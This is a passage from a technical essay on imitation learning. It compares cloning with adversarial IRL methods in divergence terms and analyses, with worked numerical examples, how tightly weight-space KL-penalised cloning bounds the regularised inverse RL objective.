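The next-state values cancel, and for a soft-optimal policy the right-hand side is again the cloning objective. This version differs from cloning only in its penalty on the reward, which still contains V(s'). *LS-IQ* (2023) describes that penalty as the average squared reward over the demonstrations and notes that it causes instability when actions are continuous.

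GAIL uses a different ψ. Ho and Ermon designed a penalty that adapts to the demonstrations and becomes severe when the reward for demonstrated actions is close to its lower limit of zero. The penalty's conjugate is, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. A classifier can estimate this divergence from samples. GAIL alternates between updating the classifier on fresh runs of the current policy and moving the policy slightly towards state-action pairs that resemble the demonstrations.

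Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks with recordings of about 50 state-action pairs each. On the humanoid, cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance, while GAIL matched the expert at every dataset size tested. On Reacher, a simpler arm task, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. GAIL needed about as much interaction with the environment as it took to train the expert by reinforcement learning. Ho and Ermon used no entropy bonus on eight of the nine tasks, which corresponds to β = 0 and is far from the equal-temperature case.

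### What each method matches

In *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) asked why IRL outperforms cloning when both recover the demonstrator's policy at their optimum. They described each method as minimising a divergence. Cloning minimises the KL divergence between action distributions in the demonstrator's states. DAgger does the same in states collected from its earlier policies. Adversarial IRL methods compare occupancy measures. GAIL uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and AIRL (Fu, Luo and Levine) uses KL(ρ_π‖ρ_D), often called the reverse KL.

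With occupancies scaled to sum to 1, the forward KL splits into two parts:

KL(ρ_D(s, a)‖ρ_π(s, a)) = KL(ρ_D(s)‖ρ_π(s)) + E_D[KL(π_D(·|s)‖π(·|s))]

Here ρ(s) is how often a policy visits state s, and π_D is the demonstrator's policy. The first part is the mismatch in states visited, which cloning leaves out, and the second is the cloning loss.

In this example, the clone is the earlier car, which has a 1% chance of drifting off the road at each step, and the demonstrator never drifts. FAIRL is a variant of AIRL that Ghasemipour and colleagues built to minimise the forward KL between occupancies. At γ = 0.99, the methods measure the clone's error as follows.

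| Method | Divergence | Value for the drifting car |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Forward KL between actions, in the demonstrator's states | 0.010 |
| FAIRL | Forward KL between occupancies | 0.698 |
| GAIL | Jensen–Shannon between occupancies | 0.434 |
| AIRL | Reverse KL between occupancies | infinite |

Almost all of the 0.698 comes from the time spent on the verge. The reverse KL is infinite because the clone visits a state the demonstrator never visits.

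Ghasemipour and colleagues wanted to know whether IRL's advantage came from matching states or from the direction of the KL divergence. The reverse KL favours copying one of the demonstrator's behaviours well over covering all of them. FAIRL keeps cloning's direction but matches occupancies. They trained each method on four simulated robots with 4, 16 or 32 demonstrations, keeping one step in 20, and repeated each run with three random seeds. The mean returns were:

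| Robot | Cloning, 4 demonstrations | Cloning, 32 demonstrations | AIRL, 4 demonstrations | FAIRL, 4 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −62 | 872 | 8,043 | 7,924 |
| Ant | 82 | 147 | 6,024 | 6,607 |
| Walker | 1,804 | 726 | 3,979 | 4,297 |
| Hopper | 1,435 | 2,253 | 3,393 | 3,379 |

FAIRL performed about as well as AIRL, so the direction of the divergence can't explain most of the gap. Ghasemipour and colleagues concluded that state matching explains most of it. DAgger, which also corrects for the states the learner visits, reached similar returns with 32 demonstrations. The size of the gap is less informative, because cloning did worse on Walker with eight times as many demonstrations, which suggests that something besides a shortage of data limited its performance.

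They left open whether the reverse KL helps when demonstrators do a task in several different ways. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, argue that it does, because cloning and GAIL can interpolate between two good behaviours and produce a bad one. For example, if half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy that averages the two steers into the obstacle.

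### An IRL method that reduced to cloning

Matching occupancies helps only if the learner can find out where its actions lead. ValueDice (Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson, 2020) minimises the reverse KL between occupancies and can train offline, using only demonstrations. It beat cloning in that setting, which was surprising because cloning is close to the best possible offline method in the worst case. Li, Xu and colleagues investigated why in *Rethinking ValueDice* (2022).

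ValueDice's offline objective uses only recorded states and gives no guidance in other states. For a finite problem with γ = 0, the cloned policy is provably one of ValueDice's optimal solutions, but the proof does not cover larger γ. For a related method that minimises the sum of absolute differences between occupancies, cloning is provably the only optimal solution, given one demonstration and a finite horizon.

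In experiments on simulated walking robots, each method received one complete demonstration. Cloning did well early in training and then deteriorated, a sign of overfitting. With a small amount of weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the network's weights, it performed as well as ValueDice and close to the expert. ValueDice had its own regulariser, with a coefficient of 0.0001, and performed poorly without it. With γ set to zero, which removes all planning, ValueDice could still beat unregularised cloning.

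These tasks are also unusually easy for cloning. The robots move almost deterministically and start from nearly the same position, so a clone that copies one complete recording can retrace it. Li and colleagues cite bounds on the clone's shortfall that grow with the horizon H for deterministic dynamics and with H² in general. Earlier comparisons, including Ho and Ermon's, used thinned recordings that left out most of the states along the path. Ghasemipour and colleagues also used thinned recordings, so their results don't show how far cloning would trail on complete ones.

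With ten demonstrations thinned to one step in 20, and access to the environment, ValueDice also failed on tasks where DAC, another adversarial method, still worked. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable optimisation, because both methods match occupancies but only DAC uses a slowly updated copy of its value network to stabilise training.

Weight decay has the same form as the weight-space KL when the weights have normal distributions with a fixed variance and the prior is centred on zero. Li and colleagues' result is therefore some evidence that a penalty like the one Watson and colleagues use can make cloning perform as well as an offline IRL method. But weight decay worked by reducing overfitting on one demonstration, and Li and colleagues did not derive a reward from the clone.

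## How does KL-regularised cloning bound the inverse reinforcement learning game, and how tightly?

If the temperatures α and β are equal, the game only returns the cloned policy, so improving on it requires β below α. Watson and colleagues' theorem for this case ties the game's reward and its learner to a single cloned policy. The resulting objective contains a KL term that depends on the states the cloned policy would visit. The theorem replaces that term with the weight-space KL, which can be computed without interacting with the environment.

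### From the game to penalised cloning

Substituting the log-ratio reward r = α log(q/p) into the objective J of the regularised IRL game gives

E_D[α log(q/p)] − E_π[α log(q/p) − β log(π/p)]

Here the reward player chooses q, and the policy player still chooses π separately. The next step sets π equal to q. The two logarithms in the second expectation are then the same and combine, which leaves the tied objective:

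J̃(q) = α E_D[log(q/p)] − (α − β) E_q[log(q/p)]

The first term is the cloning objective plus a constant. The expectation in the second term is over the states the clone visits and the actions it takes there, so it equals the policy-space KL averaged over those states, called the on-policy KL. The second term's coefficient is zero when β = α, which recovers plain cloning.

The demonstrations don't reveal the on-policy KL, because the clone may go where the demonstrator never went. The data processing inequality supplies an upper limit. In every state,

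KL(q(·|s)‖p(·|s)) ≤ KL(q(w)‖p(w))

The right-hand side doesn't mention the state, so it also limits the average over any mixture of states. Watson and colleagues accordingly describe the result as a bound for the worst-case state distribution. The on-policy KL enters J̃ with a minus sign, so replacing it with something larger can only lower the total:

J̃(q) ≥ α E_D[log(q/p)] − (α − β) KL(q(w)‖p(w))

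Taking out a factor of α gives

J̃(q) ≥ α (E_D[log q] − λ KL(q(w)‖p(w)) − E_D[log p]), with λ = (α − β)/α

The first two terms in the brackets are the penalised cloning objective, and the third is a constant. At α = 1 and β = 0.5, the penalty strength λ is 0.5.

### What the steps assume

Setting π equal to q is the most important step. Watson and colleagues justify it by assuming realisability, that is, that the network can represent the optimal policy. Maximum likelihood can then find that policy, and at β = α the clone is the best reply to its own reward. They treat a lower β as a small perturbation of this case.

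At a lower β, the clone is no longer the best reply. Suppose the clone exactly matches the demonstrator in the one-state game, going left 80% of the time, with α = 1, β = 0.5 and a uniform prior. The tied objective is 0.193 − (1 − 0.5) × 0.193 = 0.096, but the policy player can lower J to 0.039 by going left 94% of the time. If a single weight picks the action, the penalised cloning objective, with its constant included, is also 0.096. It is therefore a lower bound on the tied objective but not on the value of the game against an optimal policy player. The error is small when the temperatures are close. At β = 0.9, the tied objective is 0.173 and the optimal policy player lowers J only to 0.172.

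Realisability also means only that some setting of the network matches the optimal policy. Maximum likelihood needs enough data in enough states to find that setting, yet Watson and colleagues recommend β < α for demonstrations with insufficient coverage. The inequality holds for any q that the network can produce, so realisability matters only for treating J̃ as the objective of the original game.

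The data processing step also requires the clone and the prior to use the same network and differ only in their distributions over its weights. Averaging the network's predictions over the weight prior p(w) must reproduce the prior policy p(a|s) in every state. Suppose this average gives a policy that goes left 60% of the time, but the reward uses a uniform p(a|s) over left and right. A clone that leaves its weights at their prior has a weight-space KL of 0, but its policy-space KL from uniform is 0.020, so the inequality fails. Watson and colleagues note that matching the average to the prior policy is easy with a table of states and difficult with continuous states.

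Two further conditions are that β must not exceed α and that the weight-space KL must be finite. If β exceeds α, the on-policy KL has a positive coefficient, so an upper bound on it does not give a lower bound. An ordinary network has one fixed value for each weight, so its KL from any continuous prior is infinite and the bound is minus infinity, whatever the policy.

### A sign and a normalisation

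The theorem's last term is +E_D[log p] in the statement but −E_D[log p] in the proof. Expanding log(q/p) shows the minus sign is correct. The discrepancy doesn't affect which clone maximises the bound.

The sign error changes the value of the bound. With two actions, a uniform prior and α = 1, the constant should be +0.693, but the theorem has −0.693. The printed bound is therefore 1.386 lower than necessary, but still valid. For continuous actions, p is a density and can exceed 1. A uniform prior on actions between −0.25 and 0.25 has density 2, which would make the printed bound 1.386 too high. Watson and colleagues use actions between −1 and 1, where the density is 0.5 per dimension, so the printed bound is still valid in their setting.

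The scale of the two expectations matters more. Watson and colleagues define expectations under a policy with the unnormalised occupancy measure, which sums to 100 at γ = 0.99, while cloning code usually takes an ordinary average over the recordings, with weights that sum to 1. The data processing inequality holds at each state, so summing it over the occupancy measure gives a policy KL of at most 100 times the weight-space KL. If the weights in E_D also sum to 100, dividing everything by 100 restores λ = (α − β)/α, but if E_D is an ordinary average, λ has to be 100 times as large.

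For instance, suppose the learner stays in one state forever, a single weight determines the action at every visit, and the clone and the demonstrator both go left 80% of the time. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and both expectations taken as averages, the tied objective and the bound are both 0.096. If only the on-policy expectation is instead a sum whose weights total 100, the tied objective falls to 0.193 − 50 × 0.193 = −9.44, which is below the supposed lower bound. The rest of this section uses averages for both expectations.

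### When the bound is exact

Watson and colleagues say that the tightness of their bound depends on the data processing inequality and is "difficult to reason about". For a single state, though, the gap has an exact expression. Imagine drawing a set of weights and then an action. Once the weights are known, the clone and the prior choose actions identically, so the KL between the two joint distributions of weights and actions is just the weight-space KL. Splitting the same joint KL in the other order gives

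KL(q(w)‖p(w)) = KL(q(a|s)‖p(a|s)) + E_{a∼q}[KL(q(w|a, s)‖p(w|a, s))]

The last term is the difference that remains between the two weight distributions after conditioning on one action in state s. It is never negative, so dropping it gives the data processing inequality. The gap between J̃ and the bound is (α − β) times the average of this term over the states the clone visits.

The gap closes if the clone's weights have not moved from the prior, because both divergences are then zero. Otherwise, it closes only if the action reveals everything that distinguishes the clone's weights from the prior's. This happens if a single weight picks the action in the only state, or picks the same action in all of 100 states, so that the policy either always goes left or always goes right. In both cases, both KLs are 0.368 for a clone that goes left with probability 0.9.

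Many networks can reach equality only by staying at the prior. If every setting of the weights gives every action a positive probability, as with a softmax over actions, a single action is never enough to determine what has changed in the weights. Equality would then require the ratio q(w)/p(w) to be the same for all weights, and two distributions with a constant ratio are identical.

An invertible transformation preserves the KL exactly, because applying its inverse gives the inequality in the opposite direction. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (Scherer, Watson and colleagues, 2026) uses this when fine-tuning robot policies. Its policies draw an action from a normal distribution and then squash it into the permitted range. If two policies share the squashing function, the KL between them is the same before and after squashing, so it can be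 computed with a closed formula for normal distributions instead of estimated by sampling, as in the 2023 method. The equality doesn't extend to the step from weights to actions, because that step discards information.

The policies that Watson and colleagues used on simulated walking robots show how much that step can discard. For each action dimension, the final layer computes a weighted sum of 256 state features, using random weights. Suppose the weights have independent normal distributions with variance 1, and training shifts only their means. If the shift lies along one state's feature vector, the policy-space KL in that state equals the weight-space KL. But if 256 states have orthogonal feature vectors of length 1, and training shifts the mean output by 1 in every one of them, the policy-space KL is 0.5 in each state and the weight-space KL is 128.

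### A hundred independent states

For example, suppose a learner with a tabular policy visits 100 states, and a separate weight picks left or right in each. Each weight is equally likely to pick either action under the prior, but under the clone's distribution it picks left with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Each weight therefore contributes 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2 = 0.368 to the weight-space KL, for a total of 36.8.

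The on-policy KL is an average over states, so it is 0.368 if the learner visits only these states, in any proportion, and lower if the learner also visits states where the clone matches the prior. The weight-space KL is therefore at least 100 times too large. The gap formula gives the same figure, since seeing the action in one state reveals one weight and the other 99 still contribute a KL of 99 × 0.368 = 36.4 from the prior.

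*Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* (Burt, Ober and colleagues, 2020) proves that the KL between two distributions over whole functions is at most the weight-space KL, and that the two are equal if different weights always give different functions. Here the weights are a list of the 100 actions, so different weights do give different policies, and the KL between whole policies is also 36.8. The factor of 100 arises because the tied objective measures the change in one state at a time, while the weight-space KL adds up the changes in all of them.

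Now suppose α = 1, β = 0.5, the demonstrator goes left 90% of the time in every state, and the recordings are spread evenly over the 100 states. For the clone that matches the demonstrator, the tied objective is 0.368 − 0.5 × 0.368 = 0.184, and the bound is 0.368 − 0.5 × 36.8 = −18.0.

The looseness also changes which clone looks best. Let x be the probability of going left, the same in every state. Maximising the bound means maximising

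0.9 log x + 0.1 log(1−x) − 100λ KL((x, 1−x)‖(0.5, 0.5))

At λ = 0.5 the maximum is at x = 0.508, so the clone goes left 50.8% of the time and right 49.2%, almost the same as the prior. Its log-ratio reward is about +0.016 for left and −0.016 for right, compared with +0.588 and −1.609 for an accurate clone. The tied objective peaks at x = 0.79, so the objective itself causes a moderate pull towards the prior, but the data processing step removes nearly all of the demonstrator's preference.

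The table repeats the calculation for different numbers of states. The last column uses λ = 1/N instead of 0.5, where N is the total number of recorded actions, ten per state.

| States visited | Weight-space KL at 90% left | On-policy KL at 90% left | Best clone at λ = 0.5 | Best clone at λ = 1/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 79.0% left | 87.9% left |
| 10 | 3.68 | 0.368 | 56.7% left | 87.9% left |
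| 100 | 36.8 | 0.368 | 50.8% left | 87.9% left |
| 1,000 | 368 | 0.368 | 50.1% left | 87.9% left |

More recordings per state do not help at λ = 0.5, because the likelihood term is an average and does not grow with their number.

Independent weights are an extreme case. A neural network shares weights between states, so its gap can be much smaller. But cloning a demonstrator who makes many different choices requires many separate changes to the weights, each of which adds to the weight-space KL.

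### The Bayesian weight

The 1/N in the last column comes from Bayesian variational inference, which fits a distribution over weights by maximising the expected log-likelihood of all N observations minus a single weight-space KL. Dividing by N turns the summed log-likelihood into an average and gives the KL a coefficient of 1/N, so the penalty matters less as observations accumulate. Setting λ = 0.5 weights the penalty as if there were only two observations, regardless of the actual number.

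Watson and colleagues took their penalised cloning objective from *Parametric Gaussian Process Regressors* (2019), which subtracts an adjustable multiple of the KL from a sum over N observations. A multiplier of 1 again corresponds to λ = 1/N.

*Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors* (Lau, Knoblauch and Sharrock, 2026) explains how the objective differs slightly from the one used in variational inference. The usual method scores each candidate function's predictions separately and averages the scores, while predictively oriented methods average the predictions and then score the result. When no single function describes the data well, the usual method tends to settle on a compromise function, but predictively oriented methods can retain several different functions.

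The 100 states need the predictive version. With any one setting of the weights, the policy always takes the same action in a given state, so the other action has zero probability. Once a state's recordings include both actions, the average score is minus infinity for every distribution over weights. Averaging the predictions before scoring them gives left a probability of 0.9 and right 0.1, so the score is finite. The 1/N column therefore uses the Bayesian weight but is not an ordinary Bayesian posterior.

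Fitting the clone with λ = 1/N is sensible, but the theorem then also fixes β. With 1,000 recordings, λ = 0.001 requires β = 0.999α, and reinforcement learning at that temperature leaves the clone almost unchanged. If β stays at 0.5α while the clone is fitted with λ = 0.001, the bound is no longer guaranteed. For the clone that matches the demonstrator in 100 states, the penalised objective is then 0.331, above the tied objective of 0.184. In this example, the λ that reproduces the tied objective exactly is 0.005, which is 0.5 divided by the number of states. That value would be unknown for a neural network, and in their deep-learning experiments Watson and colleagues stopped training early instead of tuning λ.

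Even the Bayesian weight can be too strong for a large network. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022) studies variational inference with an independent normal distribution for each weight. It proves that, for a Gaussian likelihood and activation functions with odd symmetry, such as tanh, the best fit's predictions return to the prior as the network's width grows, whatever the data. The weight-space KL of the best fit stays below a limit that doesn't depend on width, and the distance the average prediction can move from the prior for a given KL shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the width. In an experiment with two observations, at −1 and +1, networks more than about 1,000 units wide gave average predictions within roughly 0.01 of the prior's.

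This is a neural-network counterpart of the 100 states. Coker and colleagues say that their bounds are too loose to be informative at the network widths people usually train. They also say that the theorem fails for ReLU, a common activation function without odd symmetry, although ReLU networks can also underfit. Their result doesn't directly apply to Watson and colleagues' policies, which have random weights only in the final layer and allow those weights to be correlated.

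Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, saw a similar problem in practice. They trained a network with five hidden layers of 500 units on 20 noisy points from a sine wave. With the weight-space KL at full strength, the network couldn't fit even the training points. Multiplying the KL by 0.001 let it fit them, but it then extrapolated badly. In a penalised clone, a single λ would have to let the policy follow the demonstrations and also return it to the prior elsewhere.

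### Penalising the policy directly

An alternative is to skip the weights and penalise the policy-space KL directly. With the 100 states, a penalty of 0.5 times the average policy-space KL gives exactly the tied objective, and the best clone goes left 79% of the time. For a finite set of actions, the KL in one state is a short sum, but it is difficult to choose which states to compute it in.

The KL penalty is easiest to compute on the recorded states, but they can leave out states where the clone diverges further from the prior. The car that drifts onto the verge, for example, spends 49.7% of its discounted time there. Suppose its clone goes left 90% of the time on the road, as the demonstrator does, and extrapolates to 99% on the verge. With a uniform prior, the KL is 0.368 on the road and 0.637 on the verge, so the on-policy KL is 0.502. At α = 1 and β = 0.5, the tied objective is 0.117.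 Penalising only the recorded states gives 0.184, which is no longer a lower bound.

Using the largest policy-space KL across all states would restore the guarantee. The average can't exceed this maximum, and by the data processing inequality, the maximum can't exceed the weight-space KL. For the car, this gives a valid bound of 0.050. When the states are camera images, however, finding the maximum means searching over every possible image.

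A related problem arises in research on Bayesian neural networks. Sun and colleagues replace the weight-space KL with a KL between distributions over functions, which they prove equals the supremum (least upper bound) of the KLs between the functions' joint outputs over all finite sets of inputs. When they chose the inputs adversarially to maximise the KL, the resulting networks generalised poorly. Their explanation is that this method tends to select inputs near the training data, where the fitted function differs most from the prior, so nothing makes the network follow the prior elsewhere. They switched to random inputs, some from the training data and some from the wider region where they wanted predictions.

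The KL computed on any finite set of inputs can underestimate the full KL. Sun and colleagues note that the weight on the KL should in principle be one over the size of the dataset, but that a larger weight helps control overfitting when the KL is an underestimate. In practice they used one over the size of each training batch. Their function-space method handled large networks better than weight-space inference did. On a set of decision problems where choosing at random scores 100 and lower is better, widening a single hidden layer from 50 to 500 units worsened the average score of weight-space inference from 52.7 to 66.2, while the function-space method went from 41.9 to 41.3.

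These results support penalising a network's outputs instead of the distribution of its weights, but the function-space KL is not the KL in the tied objective. The function-space KL compares the outputs at many inputs jointly, so for the 100 independent states it is 36.8, no smaller than the weight-space KL. It is smaller than the weight-space KL when different weights produce the same function. In the earlier example of two weights that affect the output only through their sum, the function-space KL is 0 and the weight-space KL is 1.

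The function-space KL can also be infinite. Burt and colleagues prove this for two networks with one hidden layer, ReLU activations and different widths, if both weight distributions have densities. They also prove it for a typical neural network and a non-degenerate Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that no finite set of weights can reproduce. Two policies can therefore behave similarly in every state and still have an infinite KL between their distributions over functions. *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) avoids the problem by using the same network for both distributions, so that a finite weight-space KL guarantees a finite function-space KL. Watson and colleagues' theorem has the same requirement. *Regularized KL-Divergence for Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian neural networks* (2024) proposes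 changing the divergence instead.

Burt and colleagues also tested the finite-set approximation on Bayesian linear regression, where the exact answer is available and the weight-space KL equals the function-space KL exactly. With 20 features and 40 noisy observations, the approximate methods tended to overfit because they underestimated the KL. Resampling the inputs at every training step came closer to the exact answer than the other approximations, but still overfitted somewhat.

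A learner that can interact with its environment can estimate the on-policy KL directly from the states it visits. Watson and colleagues do something close to this in an optional step that refines the reward during reinforcement learning. Averaging the log-ratio over a few samples can give a negative estimate, although a KL is never negative. They therefore use x − 1 + exp(−x), where x is the log-ratio. This is never negative, and its expected value equals the KL if the actions come from the clone. For a clone that goes left 90% of the time, it gives 0.143 for left and 2.391 for right, with a weighted average of 0.368.

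In their implementation, Watson and colleagues take the actions from a replay buffer of earlier experience and multiply the log-ratio by α to get x. Either change can bias the estimate, so the refined objective is not guaranteed to be a lower bound. They still found that it worked well, and that the refinement was less stable with the plain log-ratio.

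## What does maximising that bound achieve?

Maximising a lower bound makes sense if the goal is to make the bounded quantity large, because a bound of 5 guarantees that the quantity is at least 5. Penalised cloning gives such a guarantee for the tied objective, but IRL doesn't use that objective to choose rewards.

### How IRL scores a reward

In the regularised game, a reward's score depends on the policy player's best reply to it:

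D(r) = min over π: J(r, π, β)

IRL picks the reward with the highest D(r), called the IRL score here. The tied objective J̃(q) scores the reward r = α log(q/p) with the learner fixed at the clone q. D(r) is the minimum over all policies, including q, so D(r) ≤ J̃(q). The cloning bound is also at most J̃(q), but the theorem doesn't determine whether the bound or D(r) is larger.

The demonstrations' reward is the same in J̃(q) and D(r), so the two differ by the net return that the learner gains by switching from the clone to its best reply. Reinforcement learning after cloning is supposed to provide that gain, but the tied objective omits it.

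The IRL score matters when nobody knows the true reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour restate a known guarantee that the unregularised game's objective limits how far the learner can fall short of the demonstrator under any reward in the permitted class. The guarantee needs only enough data to estimate average rewards, so it can be informative even when the recordings are too few to learn the demonstrator's full distribution of trajectories. The tied objective tests the learner against only one reward, derived from the learner's own policy, so it gives no comparable guarantee.

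*SPRINQL* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024) derives an IRL method that learns from demonstrators of different skill. The method's optimisation problem also has a minimisation inside a maximisation. Hoang et al. point out that the inner minimisation makes upper bounds easier to find, but that an upper bound would not help the outer maximisation find a good solution. Fixing the learner at the clone gives an upper bound of this kind.

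Hoang and colleagues instead keep the minimisation and change the terms inside it. Their objective subtracts the squared distance between the learned reward and a reference reward. Expanding the square gives a product whose coefficient can be negative, and they replace negative coefficients with zero. If the values are non-negative, this cannot raise the objective for any policy, so it cannot raise the minimum either. The result is a lower bound on the score against the best reply.

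A lower bound is also useful if it equals the original objective at the current policy, because any change that raises the bound then raises the objective by at least as much. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (Arenz and Neumann, 2020) uses a lower bound to match the expert's distribution of observations. The reward in the original problem depends on the policy being trained, and the bound replaces that policy's distribution with a fixed auxiliary one. Watson and colleagues compare this procedure to expectation maximisation, which alternates between tightening a bound and raising it, but their own cloning bound has no tightening step.

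### One state and two actions

A single state is enough to show the difference. Suppose the demonstrator goes left 90% of the time, the prior is uniform, α = 1 and β = 0.5. The following figures come directly from the definitions and are not in Watson and colleagues' paper. If the clone goes left with probability x, the IRL score of its log-ratio reward is

D = 0.9 log 2x + 0.1 log 2(1−x) − 0.5 log(2x² + 2(1−x)²)

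For the clone that matches the demonstrator, the IRL score D is 0.368 − 0.247 = 0.121, while the tied objective is 0.184. The cloning bound depends on the network. It is 0.184, above D, if the weight-space KL equals the policy-space KL of 0.368, and −0.132, below D, if the weight-space KL is 1.0. It falls below D only when the weight-space KL exceeds 0.495, so here the bound has to be loose to be a lower bound on the IRL score.

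The three objectives also choose different clones.

| Objective maximised | Clone goes left | Reward for left minus right | Tied objective | IRL score | Learner goes left after training at β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 90.0% | 2.197 | 0.184 | 0.121 | 98.8% |
| Tied objective | 79.0% | 1.325 | 0.235 | 0.180 | 93.4% |
| IRL score | 75.0% | 1.099 | 0.230 | 0.184 | 90.0% |

Training at half the temperature squares the odds. IRL accounts for this by choosing a reward with odds of 3 to 1, so the trained learner ends up at the demonstrator's 9 to 1. Plain cloning starts at 9 to 1 and ends at 81 to 1. Maximising the tied objective gives a result between the two.

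No reward can have an IRL score above 0.184, because the policy player can always copy the demonstrator, which cancels the rewards and leaves only the penalty, 0.5 × 0.368. So no reward can reach the tied objective's maximum of 0.235 against a learner that responds optimally. If a single weight picks the action, the cloning bound is also 0.235 at that maximum, so the bound guarantees 0.235 on the tied objective while the IRL score is only 0.180.

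In this example, the penalty still closes about four-fifths of the difference between the plain clone's reward and IRL's, and the resulting IRL score is close to the maximum.

### When the penalty is too weak or too strong

How closely the penalty matches IRL depends on how consistent the demonstrator is. The next table shows how often the learner goes left after training, at the same temperatures.

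| Demonstrator goes left | After plain cloning | After maximising the tied objective | After IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69.2% | 63.1% | 60.0% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 93.4% | 90.0% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 98.4% | 99.0% |

The tied objective makes the learner more consistent than the 60% and 90% demonstrators, but slightly less consistent than the 99% one. To reproduce IRL's reward in this state, the penalty strength λ would have to be 0.99 for the 60% demonstrator, 0.73 for the 90% one and 0.43 for the 99% one, but the theorem sets it at 0.5 for all three.

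These figures assume that the weight-space KL equals the policy-space KL. The slack between the two makes the penalty stronger. In the earlier example with an independent weight for each state, the bound at λ = 0.5 selected a clone that went left 56.7% of the time with ten states and 50.8% with 100. Training at β = 0.5 raises those rates only to 63% and 52%, so the learner is still far less consistent than the demonstrator, which goes left 90% of the time. Here the penalty moves the reward in the same direction as IRL does, but much too far.

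A loose bound can also rank an accurate clone below one that has learned nothing. With a weight-space KL of 1.0, the accurate clone scores −0.132, while a clone that leaves its weights at the prior scores 0. A clone between the two can usually score above zero, because small moves away from the prior improve the fit in proportion to their size, while the KL grows with the square of their size.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) examines a similar problem in reward hacking, where a policy scores well on a proxy reward but badly on the true one. It proves a lower bound on a policy's gain in true reward over a base policy, using the proxy reward minus a penalty. It also proves that in some problems a policy can improve both rewards even though the bound can't rise above zero. In other problems the bound can be positive, and the paper relies on experiments to show that this happens often. A valid bound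 therefore still needs a separate check that maximising it is useful.

### A penalty that does bound the IRL score

A different divergence would repair the direction of the bound. The Rényi divergence of order k, for k greater than 1, is

R_k(q‖p) = log(Σₐ p(a) (q(a)/p(a))ᵏ) / (k − 1)

It is never smaller than the KL divergence, and it approaches the KL as k approaches 1. In one state, the learner's net return under its best reply is exactly (α − β) R_k(q‖p) with k = α/β, so

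D(r) = α E_D[log(q/p)] − (α − β) R_k(q‖p)

This is the tied objective with the KL replaced by a Rényi divergence. For the accurate clone in the example, k = 2 and the divergence is 0.495, compared with a KL of 0.368. The difference accounts for the whole gap between 0.184 and 0.121.

Watson and colleagues state the data processing inequality for all f-divergences. The Rényi divergence is an increasing function of one of these, so it too can't be larger between action distributions than between weight distributions. Penalising the weight-space Rényi divergence would therefore give a lower bound on the IRL score.

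The argument extends to many states. If the learner's best net return in any single step is at most some amount, its average over a discounted sequence of steps can't exceed that amount either. With both expectations taken as averages,

D(r) ≥ α E_D[log(q/p)] − (α − β) R_k(q(w)‖p(w))

If a single weight picks the action in the only state, this bound is exact, and maximising it gives 75%, as IRL does. With 100 independent weights the bound is still loose, since the weight-space divergence is 100 times the divergence in each state. The bound also shows why the KL version works when β is close to α, because k is then close to 1 and the two penalties are almost equal.

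*Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) also uses a bound that is accurate only in part of its range. Its method learns from expert and undesirable demonstrations, and replaces an exponential in the objective with a straight line that lies below it. The bound is exact when the reward implied by the learned Q function is zero everywhere. The line 1 + x is close to eˣ at x = 0.1 (1.100 versus 1.105) but far below it at x = 2 (3 versus 7.39).

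### Fine-tuning as two divergences

Watson and colleagues also describe their method as minimising divergences in two steps. The first is cloning, which minimises the KL from the demonstrator's actions to the clone's and needs only samples of those actions. Fine-tuning then trains a new policy π on the log-ratio reward with a penalty of strength β. Since log(q/p) = log(π/p) − log(π/q), the second step is equivalent to

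minimise over π: E_π[α KL(π‖q) − (α − β) KL(π‖p)]

where the average is over the states that π visits. The first term keeps the learner close to the clone. The clone stands in for the demonstrator here, because this direction of the KL requires the target's action probabilities, which the recordings don't contain. The second term has a minus sign, so it favours policies that differ from the prior. At β = α it vanishes and the learner simply copies the clone.

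Watson and colleagues print the second coefficient as 1 − β/α, which equals α − β only when α = 1. At α = 2 and β = 1, a clone that goes left 90% of the time should sharpen to 98.8%, but the printed formula gives 94.9%.

In the one-state example, a learner that stays at the plain clone's 90% incurs no penalty for departing from the clone and gains 0.5 × 0.368 = 0.184 for differing from the prior. Moving to 98.8% incurs a penalty of 0.066 but raises the gain to 0.314, for a net return of 0.247. The improvement over 0.184 is 0.063, which is the gap between the tied objective and the IRL score.

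With several states, the second term also affects where the learner goes. Suppose a car's clone has a 90/10 preference on the road and matches the uniform prior on the verge. Following the clone then earns a net 0.184 per step on the road and nothing on the verge. This gives the learner an incentive to return to the road that plain cloning doesn't provide.

Fine-tuning sharpens the policy more when the penalty is measured from the clone, as in Watson and colleagues' deep-learning experiments, than when it is measured from a uniform prior. With a uniform prior, training raises the clone's odds to the power α/β. With the clone as the prior, the power is 1 + α/β, so at α = 1 and β = 0.5, odds of 9 to 1 become 729 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. Setting β equal to α then squares the clone's odds, whereas with a uniform prior it returns the clone.

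The theorem still requires that β not exceed α, but that condition then matters less for improving the clone. Watson and colleagues set α to one over the number of action dimensions when they derive an upper limit on the reward. That rule would give α = 0.037 for their 27-dimensional robot hand, but they used a fine-tuning temperature of β = 0.1. If they also used that rule in training, these experiments were outside the theorem's range, though training against the clone would still sharpen the clone.

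Sharpening probably has little direct effect on the policies' test scores for robot control, because the policies sample actions from a normal distribution during training but use its mean at evaluation. Sharpening narrows the distribution and mostly leaves the mean in place. Any large improvement therefore has to come from how the reward differs between states, which a one-state example can't test.

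### More than one state

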